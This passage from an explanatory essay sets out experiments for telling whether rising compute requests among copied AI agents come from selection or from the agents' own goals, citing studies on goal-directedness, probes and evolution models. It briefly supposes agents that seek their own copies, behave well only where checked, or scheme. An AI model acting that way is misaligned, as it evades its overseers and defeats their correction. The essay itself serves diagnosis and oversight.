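- **Replacement arm:** the company deletes and copies agents every month as usual, but the agents are frozen and the copies are exact.

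If selection alone explains the trend, only the replacement arm will respond. Suppose the 10-hour agents now leave twice as many copies as the 14-hour agents and four times as many as the 18-hour agents. The average falls to 12.9 hours after one month, 11.9 after two and 11.2 after three, while every surviving lineage still requests the same number of hours as before.

If the agents are pursuing finished tasks, the learning arm should respond. Individual agents will lower their own requests, perhaps within days.

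| Explanation | Frozen arm | Learning arm | Replacement arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among agents | No change | No change | The average falls over several rounds, but no lineage changes its request |
| Goal pursuit by the agents | No change, unless agents can notice the queue during a task | Agents lower their own requests | No change from this cause |
| Goal of the coordinator or an outside selector | No change | No change | The average follows whatever serves that goal, and may stay high despite the queue |
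| Copying bias | No change | No change | No change while copies are exact |
| Drift | No change | No change | The average rises in some repeats and falls in others |

Each arm needs an otherwise identical control without the queue. Agents that rewrite their notes may change their requests regardless of their results, just as the bidding agents that Ying and colleagues studied might have become bolder with every revision. Only a difference between an arm and its control counts as a response to the queue. The company should also repeat the replacement arm several times to allow for drift.

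The case of the data-centre manager needs an additional test. If she keeps heavy users on the monthly list, the average in the replacement arm may stay at 14 or rise, even though those agents now finish fewer tasks. The company can then change her incentives, for example by making her budget independent of the centre's use. If she stops amending the list, her goal was determining which agents survived. A script that happened to favour heavy users would keep favouring them. The same test works for a coordinator that gives easy tasks to heavy users. The company can break the link between heavy use and a larger cluster, let the coordinator learn of the change, and see whether it assigns work differently.

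To detect copying bias, the company needs neutral runs with and without the queue. If the rewriting program is biased, requests will rise at about the same rate in both.

The queue cannot distinguish an agent that wants to finish tasks from one that wants to be copied, because finishing tasks serves both aims. The company could remove the queue and start copying the agents that use the least computing power. An agent that cares only about its tasks has no reason to respond, but an agent that wants copies will request less computing power if it works out the new rule. The test needs a run with both learning and replacement, because an agent that knows copying has stopped gains nothing by requesting less. The investigator should look at how individual agents change their requests between monthly rounds, because selection will also lower the average request.

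In a mixed case, the learning and replacement arms both respond, but their effects do not necessarily sum to the effect in the full system. If all the agents in the full system cut their requests to 10 hours in the first week, selection has no differences left to act on. So a fall of 3 hours in one arm and 2.8 in the other would not imply a fall of 5.8 hours in the full system.

If the agents in the learning arm don't respond, that is weaker evidence than a clear response would be. They may lack a goal, or they may have failed to connect the missed deadlines with the size of their requests. Before drawing a conclusion, the company should check that the agents can make this connection, for instance by giving them the same records and asking which requests led to missed deadlines.

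### Fixed weights do not make a fixed agent

Present language models can change their behaviour a great deal without retraining. Their weights stay the same during ordinary use, but their behaviour also depends on the context, meaning the text they are processing. If an investigator freezes only the weights, the agent can still adapt through its context.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way through mazes drawn in text. In one type of maze, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model collected the key in all 100 runs. In another, there was a key but no door, and the model picked up the key in only 17% of runs. The weights were the same in both cases, but the key was useful only in the first, which the model could tell from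 the maze and the instructions.

The frozen arm should therefore fix the prompt and notes as well as the weights, and clear the context between tasks. Even then, an agent may see the length of the queue while working and immediately lower its request. To detect this, the company could run the frozen arm once with the queue visible and once with it hidden. If requests fell only when the queue was visible, that would show that agents adapt within a single task.

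An agent can respond this way even if it isn't pursuing a goal. Its prompt might contain the line "if the queue is long, ask for 10 hours", and it can follow that line without predicting anything. Earlier selection could have spread the line through the pool. The company can check by penalizing large requests in a way that no prompt mentions, such as deleting saved files whenever a task runs beyond 10 hours. An agent that also adjusts to this penalty is probably choosing its requests based on their consequences.

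The test should include changes that ought to make no difference. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026), the experimenters determine the correct action for each condition before the model responds and keep it out of the prompt. The model picks one of six action codes, and the experimenters check whether its choice changes when decisive information changes and stays the same when an irrelevant cue changes. In the company's case, the irrelevant cue could be a display of the queue at a data centre that its agents never use. An agent that lowers its request when it sees that display is reacting to the word "queue" rather than to the consequences of waiting.

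### Scores for goal-directedness

The tests so far ask whether a system adapts. Other researchers try to measure how well a goal explains what a system does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of the same behaviour. A device description says which output follows each input. An agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best actions for reaching it. If both are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

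probability of an agent = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions taken together, and D is the corresponding probability under the device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device descriptions could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions gave its path a probability more than 250 million times as high as the agent descriptions did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions gave the higher probability, by a factor of about 940. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent. One that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, although an observer might have said it wanted to avoid walls.

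A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. Kenton and colleagues object that this method is based only on what a system actually does, so it may classify an accidentally perfect system, such as the rock in the pipe, as an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues propose a graded score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The calculation starts with model policies that pursue the goal with different degrees of competence, β. For a single decision they have this form:

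model probability of an action = exp(β × expected utility of the action) / sum of exp(β × expected utility) over all actions

If β is zero, the model acts at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably. For each level of expected utility, these are the most random policies that achieve it, so they assume nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. The score is then:

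MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log(model probability of the action taken) − log(1 / number of actions)]

For several decisions, the bracketed terms are added together before averaging.

In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model does the same, so the average log probability it gives the mouse's actions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero.

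A policy gets a lower MEG score for doing well at an easy task than at a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG for the best possible policy in a small grid world where the aim was to reach a goal area. The score was 37.8 when this area was one square and 16.8 when it was three, since more policies would reach a larger area by accident. Likewise, if almost any request would finish the company's tasks, a high completion rate will be poor evidence that agents chose their requests in order to finish them.

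### One score for an agent and another for the pool

The whole pool can score high even when every agent in it scores zero. Suppose the company runs the same experiment many times, starting each run with 50 agents that always ask for 8 hours and 50 that always ask for 14. In half of the runs, the agents that ask for 8 hours finish more tasks, and in the other half, those that ask for 14 do. The agents with the better request leave twice as many copies as the others, so they make up 80% of the pool after two monthly rounds.

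An agent drawn at random from the final pool makes a request that suits the conditions with probability 0.8. The pool's MEG, with finishing tasks as the goal, is therefore 0.19, the same as the mouse's. But an agent that always asks for 14 hours makes the better request in only half of the runs, so its own MEG is zero.

| What happens in the pool | MEG of one agent | MEG of the pool |
|---|---|---|
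| Agents have fixed requests, and selection acts for two rounds | 0 | 0.19 |
| Every agent makes the better request 80% of the time, without selection | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Half of the agents always make the better request, and half always make the worse one | 0.69 | 0 |

The agents in the last row that always make the worse request get the maximum score. This is because MacDermott and colleagues define MEG so that consistently thwarting a goal scores as high as achieving it. The two groups cancel out, so the pool scores zero. A low score for a pool is therefore not evidence that its members lack goals.

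An analyst can easily mix up the two scores. If she calculated a single score from the final requests of all surviving agents, she would get 0.19 and might attribute it to the agents. To score an agent, she has to test that same agent, or exact copies of it, both when large requests are rewarded and when small ones are.

Testing under only one set of conditions is just as misleading. If large requests are always rewarded, an agent that always asks for 14 hours makes the right choice every time and scores 0.69, the maximum. Changing what is rewarded lowers its score to zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions observed, and suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might separate true goals from spurious ones.

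Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, define a score that concerns the creation process more directly. It measures how much more likely a policy is to come from a procedure that optimises for some reward than from a less goal-directed procedure, such as picking policies at random. For language models, they trained a classifier on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The classifier learned to distinguish models that had received feedback on one word fragment per example from models that had received feedback on every fragment, and it also worked on models trained with different data. This is evidence about how training rewarded a model, but the classifier does not test whether the finished model would adapt if its actions had different effects.

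### Looking inside one agent

Behaviour alone can be misleading when an agent pursues a goal incompetently, so Arghal and colleagues compared what GPT-OSS-20B did in mazes with what it seemed to represent about them. They used square grids with sides of 7 to 15 cells, ranging from open floors to dense mazes. The model saw the whole grid and chose one move at a time. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids.

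The share of the model's moves that were the best available fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. Density mattered more, with the share falling from 100% on open floors to 67% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a habit such as going right. It was less consistent when a maze contained irrelevant objects. In the mazes with a useless key, 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time.

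To study the model's internal picture of the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict each cell's contents from the model's activations. The better type of probe was right for about 70% of cells. It usually placed the model and the goal within two cells of their true positions but represented walls poorly. The researchers then checked whether each move made sense on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 58% were among the best moves on the decoded one. They take this to mean that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

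That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is moderate. There are only four moves, and often two of them are equally good, so some mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map (87% against 83%), which suggests that the probes missed some of the model's information about the grid.

After the model had reasoned about its move, the probes' accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. But when Arghal and colleagues altered the activations, the model's moves changed only if they intervened in all layers at once. A probe can detect information that the model does not use, so it remains uncertain whether the decoded map guides the model's moves.

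It would help the company to judge an agent's requests by what the agent believes. Suppose an agent in the learning arm keeps asking for 14 hours. If it has wrongly noted that the queue applies only to requests above 20 hours, its behaviour fits the goal of finishing tasks after all. The company could test this explanation by correcting the note and watching the next request, and notes are much easier to read and edit than activations.

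### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness as a property of a system itself. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Part of their argument is that the same behavior can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that approaches a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may take the same path in each case.

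They also doubt that probes can find goals inside a model. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a good reason to be cautious about reading goals from raw weights, but weak evidence against Xu and Rivera or Arghal and colleagues, who used activations from large language models.

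Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, because agency would then be a fact about the perspective and not about the system. They propose instead an objective requirement that a system's own past activity must change the rules by which it processes information. An ordinary thermostat does not meet this requirement. An agent that learns does, and so does a pool under selection, because the results of each round change how the pool as a whole responds to the next tasks. This does not contradict their account, since they present the condition as necessary but not sufficient, but it means that the condition cannot distinguish a pool under selection from an agent that learns.

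Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score depends on the choice of variables, as MacDermott and colleagues themselves say, and that behaviour usually fits several goals. An investigator can separate two of these goals only by finding a change that serves one and not the other. But the three arms don't require identifying the exact goal. If agents lower their requests when they can learn and the company replaces none of them, then the change happened within agents, whichever goal best describes their behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

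Their objection is most serious for agents that respond to one another. They imagine two mice that smell the cheese and watch each other. What one mouse should do depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to score either mouse grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The company's queue creates a similar problem. If half the agents cut their requests, the queue may clear, and the other half then have no reason to cut theirs. They would seem to have no goal, although they had responded sensibly to the others.

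The company can partly get around this by testing one agent at a time. It freezes the other 99, so the queue stays the same, and lets that one agent learn. After repeating this for a sample of agents, it knows how each responds to a fixed environment. It would still have to run the whole pool to find out what the agents do when they all adapt at once.

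## Check speed, foresight and whether the variants came first

How a pool copes with something new can also help identify the cause. Suppose the company introduces a rule that shuts down almost all of its agents, and a few survive. The survivors may have been different before the rule arrived, and selection only had to keep them. Or they may have been ordinary agents that changed when they encountered the rule. They can look the same in both cases. Bacteriologists had argued over a similar question for about twenty years before two researchers found a way to answer it by measuring how much the number of survivors varies.

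### The fluctuation test

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the liquid clears as the bacteria die. Hours or days later it often turns cloudy again, because a few resistant bacteria have multiplied. Some biologists thought that contact with the virus had made these bacteria resistant. Others thought that mutations had made them resistant earlier, and that the virus killed the rest. *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) pointed out that testing the survivors again cannot show which view is right, because both imply that survivors and their offspring are resistant.

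Luria and Delbrück counted the bacteria that survived exposure to a virus in many separate cultures. They started each culture from a few hundred bacteria at most, let it grow to more than 100 million, and spread all or part of it on a plate covered with the virus. If every bacterium has the same small chance of becoming resistant on contact, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. If mutations come first, a mutant that arises early has time to multiply, so a few cultures will contain very many resistant bacteria and most will contain few or none.

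To check their counting method, Luria and Delbrück took ten samples from a single culture. In one check the samples averaged 3.3 resistant bacteria, with a variance of 3.8. In 19 separate cultures the average was similar, at 3.8, but the variance was 40.8. According to Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, that was the lowest variance in any of the smaller sets of parallel cultures. In a larger set of 87 cultures, 29 had no resistant bacteria and four had more than 200. Luria and Delbrück concluded that the mutations had come first. They had wanted to measure how the proportion of resistant bacteria grows over time, and were frustrated that their counts changed from day to day. Then they realised that early mutations would produce such fluctuations.

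### Ten pools of agents

The company could run the same test on its agents. It grows ten separate pools, each from a single agent with the same prompt. In each of ten rounds, it replaces every agent with two copies with rewritten prompts, so each pool ends with 1,024 agents. It does not select among them. It then switches on a program that shuts down any agent that keeps processors it isn't using. Each agent faces the program alone and gets one warning. A few agents release their idle processors and survive, either because an earlier rewrite happened to add a line about this to their prompts or because they worked out what to do from the warning.

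Here are two possible results, both with an average of 4 survivors per pool:

| Survivors in the ten pools | Mean | Variance | Expected if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 4, 1, 7, 4, 3, 5, 2, 6 | 4 | 4 | Each agent has the same small chance of responding to the warning |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 35, 0, 2, 0, 0, 2 | 4 | 119 | The line arose earlier in a few agents and multiplied |

In the first row, the squared distances from the mean add up to 36, and dividing by 9 (one less than the number of pools) gives a variance of 4. In the second row, they add up to 1,074, which gives a variance of about 119. With ten pools and a mean of 4, the variance would exceed 7.5 by luck alone only about one time in 20.

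The large variance follows from the way a pool grows. Let a be the chance that one rewrite adds the line. The last round makes 1,024 agents, so it adds 1,024a carriers on average. The round before makes half as many agents, but each of them leaves two copies, so it also contributes 1,024a carriers to the final pool. Every earlier round contributes the same amount. The contribution to the variance, however, doubles with each step back, because a few large families make the total less predictable than many small ones. If the mean is 4, then 1,024a is 0.4, and:

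mean = 0.4 × 10 = 4

variance = 0.4 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 409

Most sets of ten pools will show a variance well below 409, because much of that variance comes from very rare pools in which the line appears in the first or second round. In the table, the 35 survivors could be 32 descendants of one agent that gained the line in the fifth round, plus three agents from later rewrites. About 45% of pools should have no survivors, compared with 2% if agents respond to the warning independently.

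The company should also repeat the check on the counting method by dividing one large pool at random into ten groups just before switching on the program. If the counts from these groups still vary much more than would be expected from a Poisson distribution, the test conditions differ between groups. For example, warnings may be reaching some groups late.

### What an uneven count leaves open

A high variance is evidence that the survivors inherited something useful, but they may still have responded to the warning. Luria and Delbrück allowed that a mutation might only predispose a bacterium to survive an infection, and that the infection might then make it fully immune. Similarly, an early rewrite might have added "read every warning carefully" to one agent's prompt. If its 32 descendants survived because they understood the warning and changed their behaviour in response, the counts would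 be just as uneven.

A high variance does not rule out a mixture either. Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues re-examined the two largest sets of cultures from 1943 in *Luria-Delbrück, revisited* (2017). In one set, the data ruled out contact with the virus as the only source of resistance. But mutation alone was only two to three times as probable as a combination of mutation and contact, which is weak evidence for mutation alone. In the other set, the jackpots were too large for any of these explanations, so contamination or some further process may have played a part. The invented counts do not rule out a mixture either. Without the pool of 35, the other nine average 0.56 survivors with a variance of 0.78, which is about what one would expect if a few agents had simply responded to the warning.

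The original result was clear partly because of the bacteria used. Greenspan and Kukan note that the strain happened to lack a working CRISPR-Cas system, a defence that lets roughly half of bacteria acquire immunity from contact with a virus and pass it on. Agents that write notes and hand them to their copies are more like bacteria with this defence, so the company should expect a mixture of variants that came first and changes acquired in response.

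Communication between agents can produce a false jackpot. Suppose no prompt contained the useful line, but one agent in the fifth pool understood the warning and explained it in a shared note, which 34 others then read. The count would again be 35, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that the variants came first. To prevent this, each agent has to encounter the program without communicating with the others.

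A rewriting model with access to the scores causes the opposite error. If the scores include results against the new program, the model may add the right line to a few prompts in every pool during the last round. The counts would then be fairly even, as if agents had responded to the warning, though the line was already in their prompts. An even count would also mean little in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because parents read their own test results before writing a variant.

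The company can avoid most of these problems because, unlike Luria and Delbrück, it can save every agent before the test. It can then run several copies of each survivor's saved version against the program, wording the warning differently each time. Most of these copies should survive if the survivors inherited something useful, but only about 1 in 256 should if the survivors were merely lucky, the same rate as for other agents. Running the copies again without a warning separates agents that always release idle processors from those that do so only because they understood what would happen.

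An investigator who can't grow parallel pools may still be able to follow the same agents through a change. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) reports such a comparison for 42 communities of AI agents. Members' language tended to converge over time in 23 of them. But among agents active in at least 10 of 18 weeks, language mostly stayed as varied as before or became more varied. No community that converged as a whole showed significant convergence among these long-standing members. The convergence came from changes in who was present, so individual adaptation explains it poorly. Copying need not have been involved either, since agents may have joined communities that already suited them.

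### How fast the three mechanisms can be

Selection can only spread variants that already exist, and spreading them takes time. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to compare the speed of selection with that of two other mechanisms. In each generation, every individual picks one of two actions, and the state of the environment determines which action lets it reproduce. A lineage that always picks the same action dies out as soon as the other one succeeds. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is therefore one whose members pick each action as often as it succeeds.

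The environment then changes, so that an action that used to succeed 40% of the time succeeds 60% of the time. In their main example, one individual in 10,000 already picks this action 60% of the time, and all the others pick it 40% of the time. The mechanisms differ in what happens to the others:

- **Darwinian evolution:** they never change, and the better-adapted lineage gradually outgrows them.
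- **Lamarckian evolution:** they also learn. In each generation they close a fixed fraction, λ, of the gap between their behaviour and the best one, and their offspring inherit the improvement.
- **Agent-directed evolution:** before learning, they generate several variants of their behaviour, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ. An outside evaluator identifies the best variant, and they continue from there. The agent decides how many variants to generate.

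Natural selection operates in the Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed populations. Lo and Zhao measure how much growth a population loses because its average behaviour is not the best one. With λ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the Darwinian population takes about 145 generations to cut this loss to 1% of its initial value, and the Lamarckian population takes 22. The agent-directed population takes 6.2 generations if it generates one variant per generation and 3.9 if it generates ten.

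They also derive the rate at which the loss shrinks in the long run:

Darwinian rate = 2Δ

Lamarckian rate = −2 ln(1 − λ)

agent-directed rate = −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G

Δ is the better-adapted lineage's advantage in log growth per generation, and G is the average gain from the best variant. The factor of 2 appears because the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap. In the example, the rates are 0.16, 0.21 and 0.82.

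The ranking depends on how well individuals learn. Lo and Zhao prove that it holds when λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is 0.078 in the example, and the population has to come close enough to the best behaviour. If λ is 0.01, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations to reach the 1% mark, longer than Darwinian evolution.

The model also makes search easier than it often is in practice. Every variant moves in the right direction, and the evaluator always identifies the best one. (If the evaluator has the wrong target, faster search produces the wrong behaviour sooner.) The model has no mutation, so Darwinian evolution produces no new variants.

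Fast adaptation doesn't prove that an agent is pursuing a goal. If the company had a script write ten versions of every prompt, test them all and keep the best, its pool might adapt as fast as one directed by an agent, even if no agent cared about the result. Speed is more useful as evidence that selection isn't the only cause. Copying rates limit how fast selection can spread a trait, so if a trait spreads faster than that, something else must be contributing.

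### Start with a rarer variant

That limit is easy to calculate. Suppose large requests have stopped paying, and agents that ask for 10 hours now leave seven copies for every three that the same number of 14-hour agents leave. The odds of the 10-hour trait (the share of agents that have it divided by the share that don't) multiply by 7/3 in every round. If R is this factor:

odds after t rounds = starting odds × Rᵗ

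The trait reaches half of the pool when the odds are 1, so:

rounds to reach half = ln(1 / starting odds) / ln R

If 1 agent in 100 has the trait at first, the starting odds are 1/99, and the trait reaches half of the pool in ln 99 / ln(7/3), or about 5.4 rounds. If 1 in 10,000 has it at first, this takes about 10.9 rounds. If half of the pool had the trait after two rounds in either case, selection at this strength could not fully explain the spread.

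Comparing several starting shares is more informative than timing a single run. Suppose that there is no selection, but every 14-hour agent closes a tenth of the gap to 10 hours in each round. The average request then falls halfway, to 12 hours, in about the same time whatever the starting share:

| Share of agents that ask for 10 hours at the start | Rounds until the average is 12 hours, selection alone | Rounds until the average is 12 hours, learning alone |
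|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.9 | 6.6 |

Selection is faster than learning in the first row and slower in the other two, so either explanation could fit a single run of six or seven rounds. But selection takes about 2.7 rounds longer whenever the variant starts ten times rarer. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. In their Darwinian example, it is about 28 generations for each tenfold reduction, and it grows without limit as the variant gets rarer. Under their other two mechanisms, the expected time stays below a fixed limit even if no member of the population has the variant at the start.

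To look for the delay, the company would seed otherwise identical pools with different numbers of 10-hour agents. It would need large pools and several runs of each, because chance can eliminate a rare variant. If the number of copies an agent leaves follows a Poisson distribution, a lineage that starts with one favoured agent will die out about 13% of the time.

Rewriting can hide the delay. Suppose that in every round the rewriting program also turns 1% of the 14-hour copies into 10-hour ones. The trait then reaches half of the pool in just under five rounds if it starts at 1 in 100, and just under six if it starts at 1 in 10,000. The difference is only about one round, even though selection still causes most of the spread. The company should therefore use exact copies in this test, or measure how often rewriting produces the variant.

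Imitation can create the same delay without selection among agents. If 14-hour agents switch after reading a successful 10-hour agent's notes, the switch will spread slowly at first because there are few successful 10-hour agents to learn from. A record of individual requests would show whether agents switched or other agents replaced them.

### Vary what agents hear and what the company keeps

Selection depends on which agents the company actually keeps. An agent that understands an announcement can respond to what the company says it will keep, even before the first deletion. The company can distinguish the two effects by independently varying what it announces and what it keeps across four copies of a pool.

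Suppose half of the agents in each pool have been requesting 10 hours and half have been requesting 18, an average of 14. The company tells two of the pools that it will keep agents with small requests, and the other two that it will keep agents with large ones. In each pair, the announcement is true for one pool and false for the other. In every pool, the agents the company actually favours leave seven copies for every three that the others leave.

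| Announcement | Actual rule | Average after one round if only selection acts | Agents that want copies and believe the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small requests stay | Small requests stay | 12.4 | Ask for less before the first deletion |
| Small requests stay | Large requests stay | 15.6 | Ask for less before the first deletion |
| Large requests stay | Small requests stay | 12.4 | Ask for more before the first deletion |
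| Large requests stay | Large requests stay | 15.6 | Ask for more before the first deletion |

The change over a full round can separate the two explanations only in the pools with false announcements, where they predict opposite changes. In the other two pools, both explanations predict a change in the same direction, and only its timing can separate them. Agents that can see who survived may stop believing a false announcement, so the first month is the best one to examine.

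False announcements may also make agents distrust the company later. The company could instead announce a real change in advance. Suppose it says in March that at the end of June it will keep the agents that asked for the least computing power during June, and that until then it will keep the most productive ones. If larger requests still help agents finish tasks, selection will push the average request up through March, April and May. An agent that wants copies and plans well will cut its requests at the beginning of June, because cutting them in March would leave it with fewer copies before then. An investigator who looked only at the days after the announcement would miss this cut.

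A language model might also ask for less because it reads the announcement as a hint about what the company wants. To check, the company could tell another pool that it prefers small requests but will choose the survivors by lot, and then do so. Agents that cut their requests in that pool are not doing it to gain copies. If no agents respond to any announcement, the company should check that they understood the rule, as in the learning arm.

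### Losses that pay off later

An observer might see foresight in an agent that accepts a loss now and gains from it later. But selection can favour such a pattern without any planning, as Harris shows in a model of AI systems that design their successors. The model is a branching tree of programs. Each program produces successors with fixed probabilities, and no design ever recurs. People control fitness by deciding how much computing power to give each program's descendants. In the long run, a program's success depends on its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its descendants multiply per generation:

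lineage exponent = limit, as s grows, of (number of descendants after s generations)^(1/s)

Suppose program A leaves two copies in the first round, and its descendants then multiply by 1.1 in every round. Program B leaves half a copy on average, but its descendants multiply by 1.5. After five rounds, A has 2.9 descendants on average and B has 2.5. After six, A has 3.2 and B has 3.8, and B's share of the population keeps growing towards 100%. The lineage exponents are 1.1 and 1.5, so the first round doesn't change the final outcome.

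B's successors do well because of how B happens to design them, and B doesn't have to represent their future. Harris avoids attributing intentions to the programs because their designs follow mechanically from their code. He says a temporary loss of fitness may be necessary for long-term success. People could most easily mistake a lineage for a planner in that case.

Conversely, a lineage can flourish for several rounds and still disappear. Harris proves that a program's lineage exponent is never higher than its ancestor's, because all of the program's descendants also descend from that ancestor. When all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent has fallen below the founder's will eventually shrink toward a zero share of the population. In one of his examples, the founder has a fitness of 1 but a lineage exponent of 2, because its best line of descendants gets ever closer to a fitness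 of 2 without reaching it. Measuring only the founder's current fitness would badly underestimate its lineage.

Biologists call a related effect "survival of the flattest". For example, one prompt might produce three copies per round, of which rewriting ruins half, while another produces two, of which rewriting ruins a tenth. The first then has 1.5 working copies on average and the second 1.8, so the second spreads faster even though it produces fewer copies. It does so because it withstands rewriting better, but it could look as if it were giving up output for safety. Harris reports that experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

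Programs in his model can't communicate or adjust their designs to what others do. The model therefore shows that a lineage can make sacrifices that later benefit it without planning, but not that real AI systems do so this way. The company could test B for planning by announcing that it will close the pool after three rounds, before the lineage can benefit from the sacrifice. If B understands this and was accepting the loss for the sake of later copies, it should start designing successors that do well immediately. If its designs don't depend on what it expects, it will produce the same weak first generation as before.

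### Anticipation that selection has built in

Many trees drop their leaves before the first hard frost, though no tree predicts the weather. Because winter came every year, trees that dropped their leaves as the days shortened left more offspring. Selection can produce the same kind of anticipation in the company's agents, because the deletions always come at the end of the month. A prompt that includes "take short tasks in the last week of the month" will raise an agent's count of finished tasks just before the company checks it. After enough rounds, most of the pool may change its behaviour shortly before every deletion, as if the agents knew it was coming.

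If the company moves one deletion to the 12th and announces the new date, agents that follow this line will still wait until the last week to take short tasks, while an agent that understands why short tasks help will take them earlier. A single changed date may not be enough to tell them apart, because selection could also have spread a more general line, such as "take short tasks when a deletion is close". The event has to differ from earlier ones in a way that no inherited rule covers.

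Language models make this harder, because an event that is new to the pool may resemble events described in the model's training text. That text includes many accounts of people preparing for performance reviews and redundancies, so the model may have learned to react to such announcements before the company first copied it. A rule with no obvious precedent is therefore a better test. For example, the company could announce that this month it will keep only agents that ask for an odd number of hours. Earlier rounds would not have favoured a switch from 14 hours to 13.

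## Choose a response that fits the cause

Measures that would stop a scheming agent may not affect selection, and vice versa. The table compares six common responses for the company whose agents' requests rose from 10 to 14 processor-hours per task.

| Response | Selection among agents | Goal pursuit by an agent or the coordinator | Goal of an outside selector | Chance or copying bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
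| Remove one component | Little effect while its relatives remain | Can work, unless copies or successors share the goal | Little effect, because the selector will keep others like it | No effect on bias, and usually little on drift |
| Retrain it | Little effect, because uncorrected agents may displace it | Can work if training changes the goal and not just behaviour in tests | Little effect, because the selector may drop it | Little effect, unless the company corrects the rewriting program |
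| Tell it the rules | No effect on agents that cannot act on them | Can work quickly, perhaps only where the company checks | No effect, unless the selector also learns that someone is checking | No effect, unless the rewriting program receives the rule |
| Change the retention rule | Works over several rounds | Agents that want copies adapt to the new rule | Works only if the selector cannot override it | Can offset bias but does not remove it; drift continues |
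| Limit copying | Slows the trend without reversing it | Limits how many agents share the goal, but not what each one does | Slows the selector down | Slows bias, but increases drift if few agents leave copies |
| Change the outside selector's incentives | Works if selectors then choose differently | No direct effect | Addresses the cause | No effect |

Suppose 60 of the 100 agents make large requests, and each of them leaves, on average, seven copies for every three that one of the other agents leaves. After the next monthly round, agents that make large requests will make up 77.8% of the pool. If the company deletes one of them before the round, they will still make up 77.5%. Deleting an agent that pursues a goal of its own can achieve much more, but the company also has to look for copies of that agent and for successors it designed. Replacing a coordinator is simpler, because there is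 only one.

Retraining a single agent can work against the company. The company rents its language model, so it would probably retrain the agent by rewriting the agent's prompt and notes. If the corrected agent finishes fewer tasks, the next monthly round may delete it. If the rewriting program is biased, it will gradually undo the correction in the agent's copies. An agent with an unwanted goal may also learn to behave well only in situations like those in its training, so the company should test it in others.

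A warning works only on agents that can act on it. An agent that wants to finish its tasks may change its request when warned, but one that follows a fixed line in its prompt will not. The data-centre manager might also stop amending the monthly list if she learned someone was auditing it. If the cause is copying bias, the company could instruct the rewriting program, rather than the agents, to leave the number of hours unchanged.

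Changing the retention rule addresses selection directly. The company could start copying the agents that finish the most tasks per processor-hour, but it would have to make sure that this rule actually determines which agents survive. The new rule may also change correlated traits, as when the token market of Pilgrim and colleagues made agents less accurate. A rule that favours small requests can also counteract a copying bias, but the bias will reappear as soon as the company drops the rule.

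Limits on copying mainly slow selection. If half of the agents make large requests and the company replaces the whole pool, their share rises to 70% in one round. If it replaces only ten agents, chosen at random, and 70% of the new copies make large requests, the share rises to 52%. The company should limit the number of copies rather than the number of parents, because using fewer parents increases drift.

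Changing the outside selector's incentives matters most when that person's aim set the direction of the trend. For example, the manager's budget could stop depending on how much the data centre is used. Changing incentives can also work on selectors who never intended the trend. Users of public agent templates, for instance, might choose differently if they had to pay for their own computing power.

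### When every component passes its check

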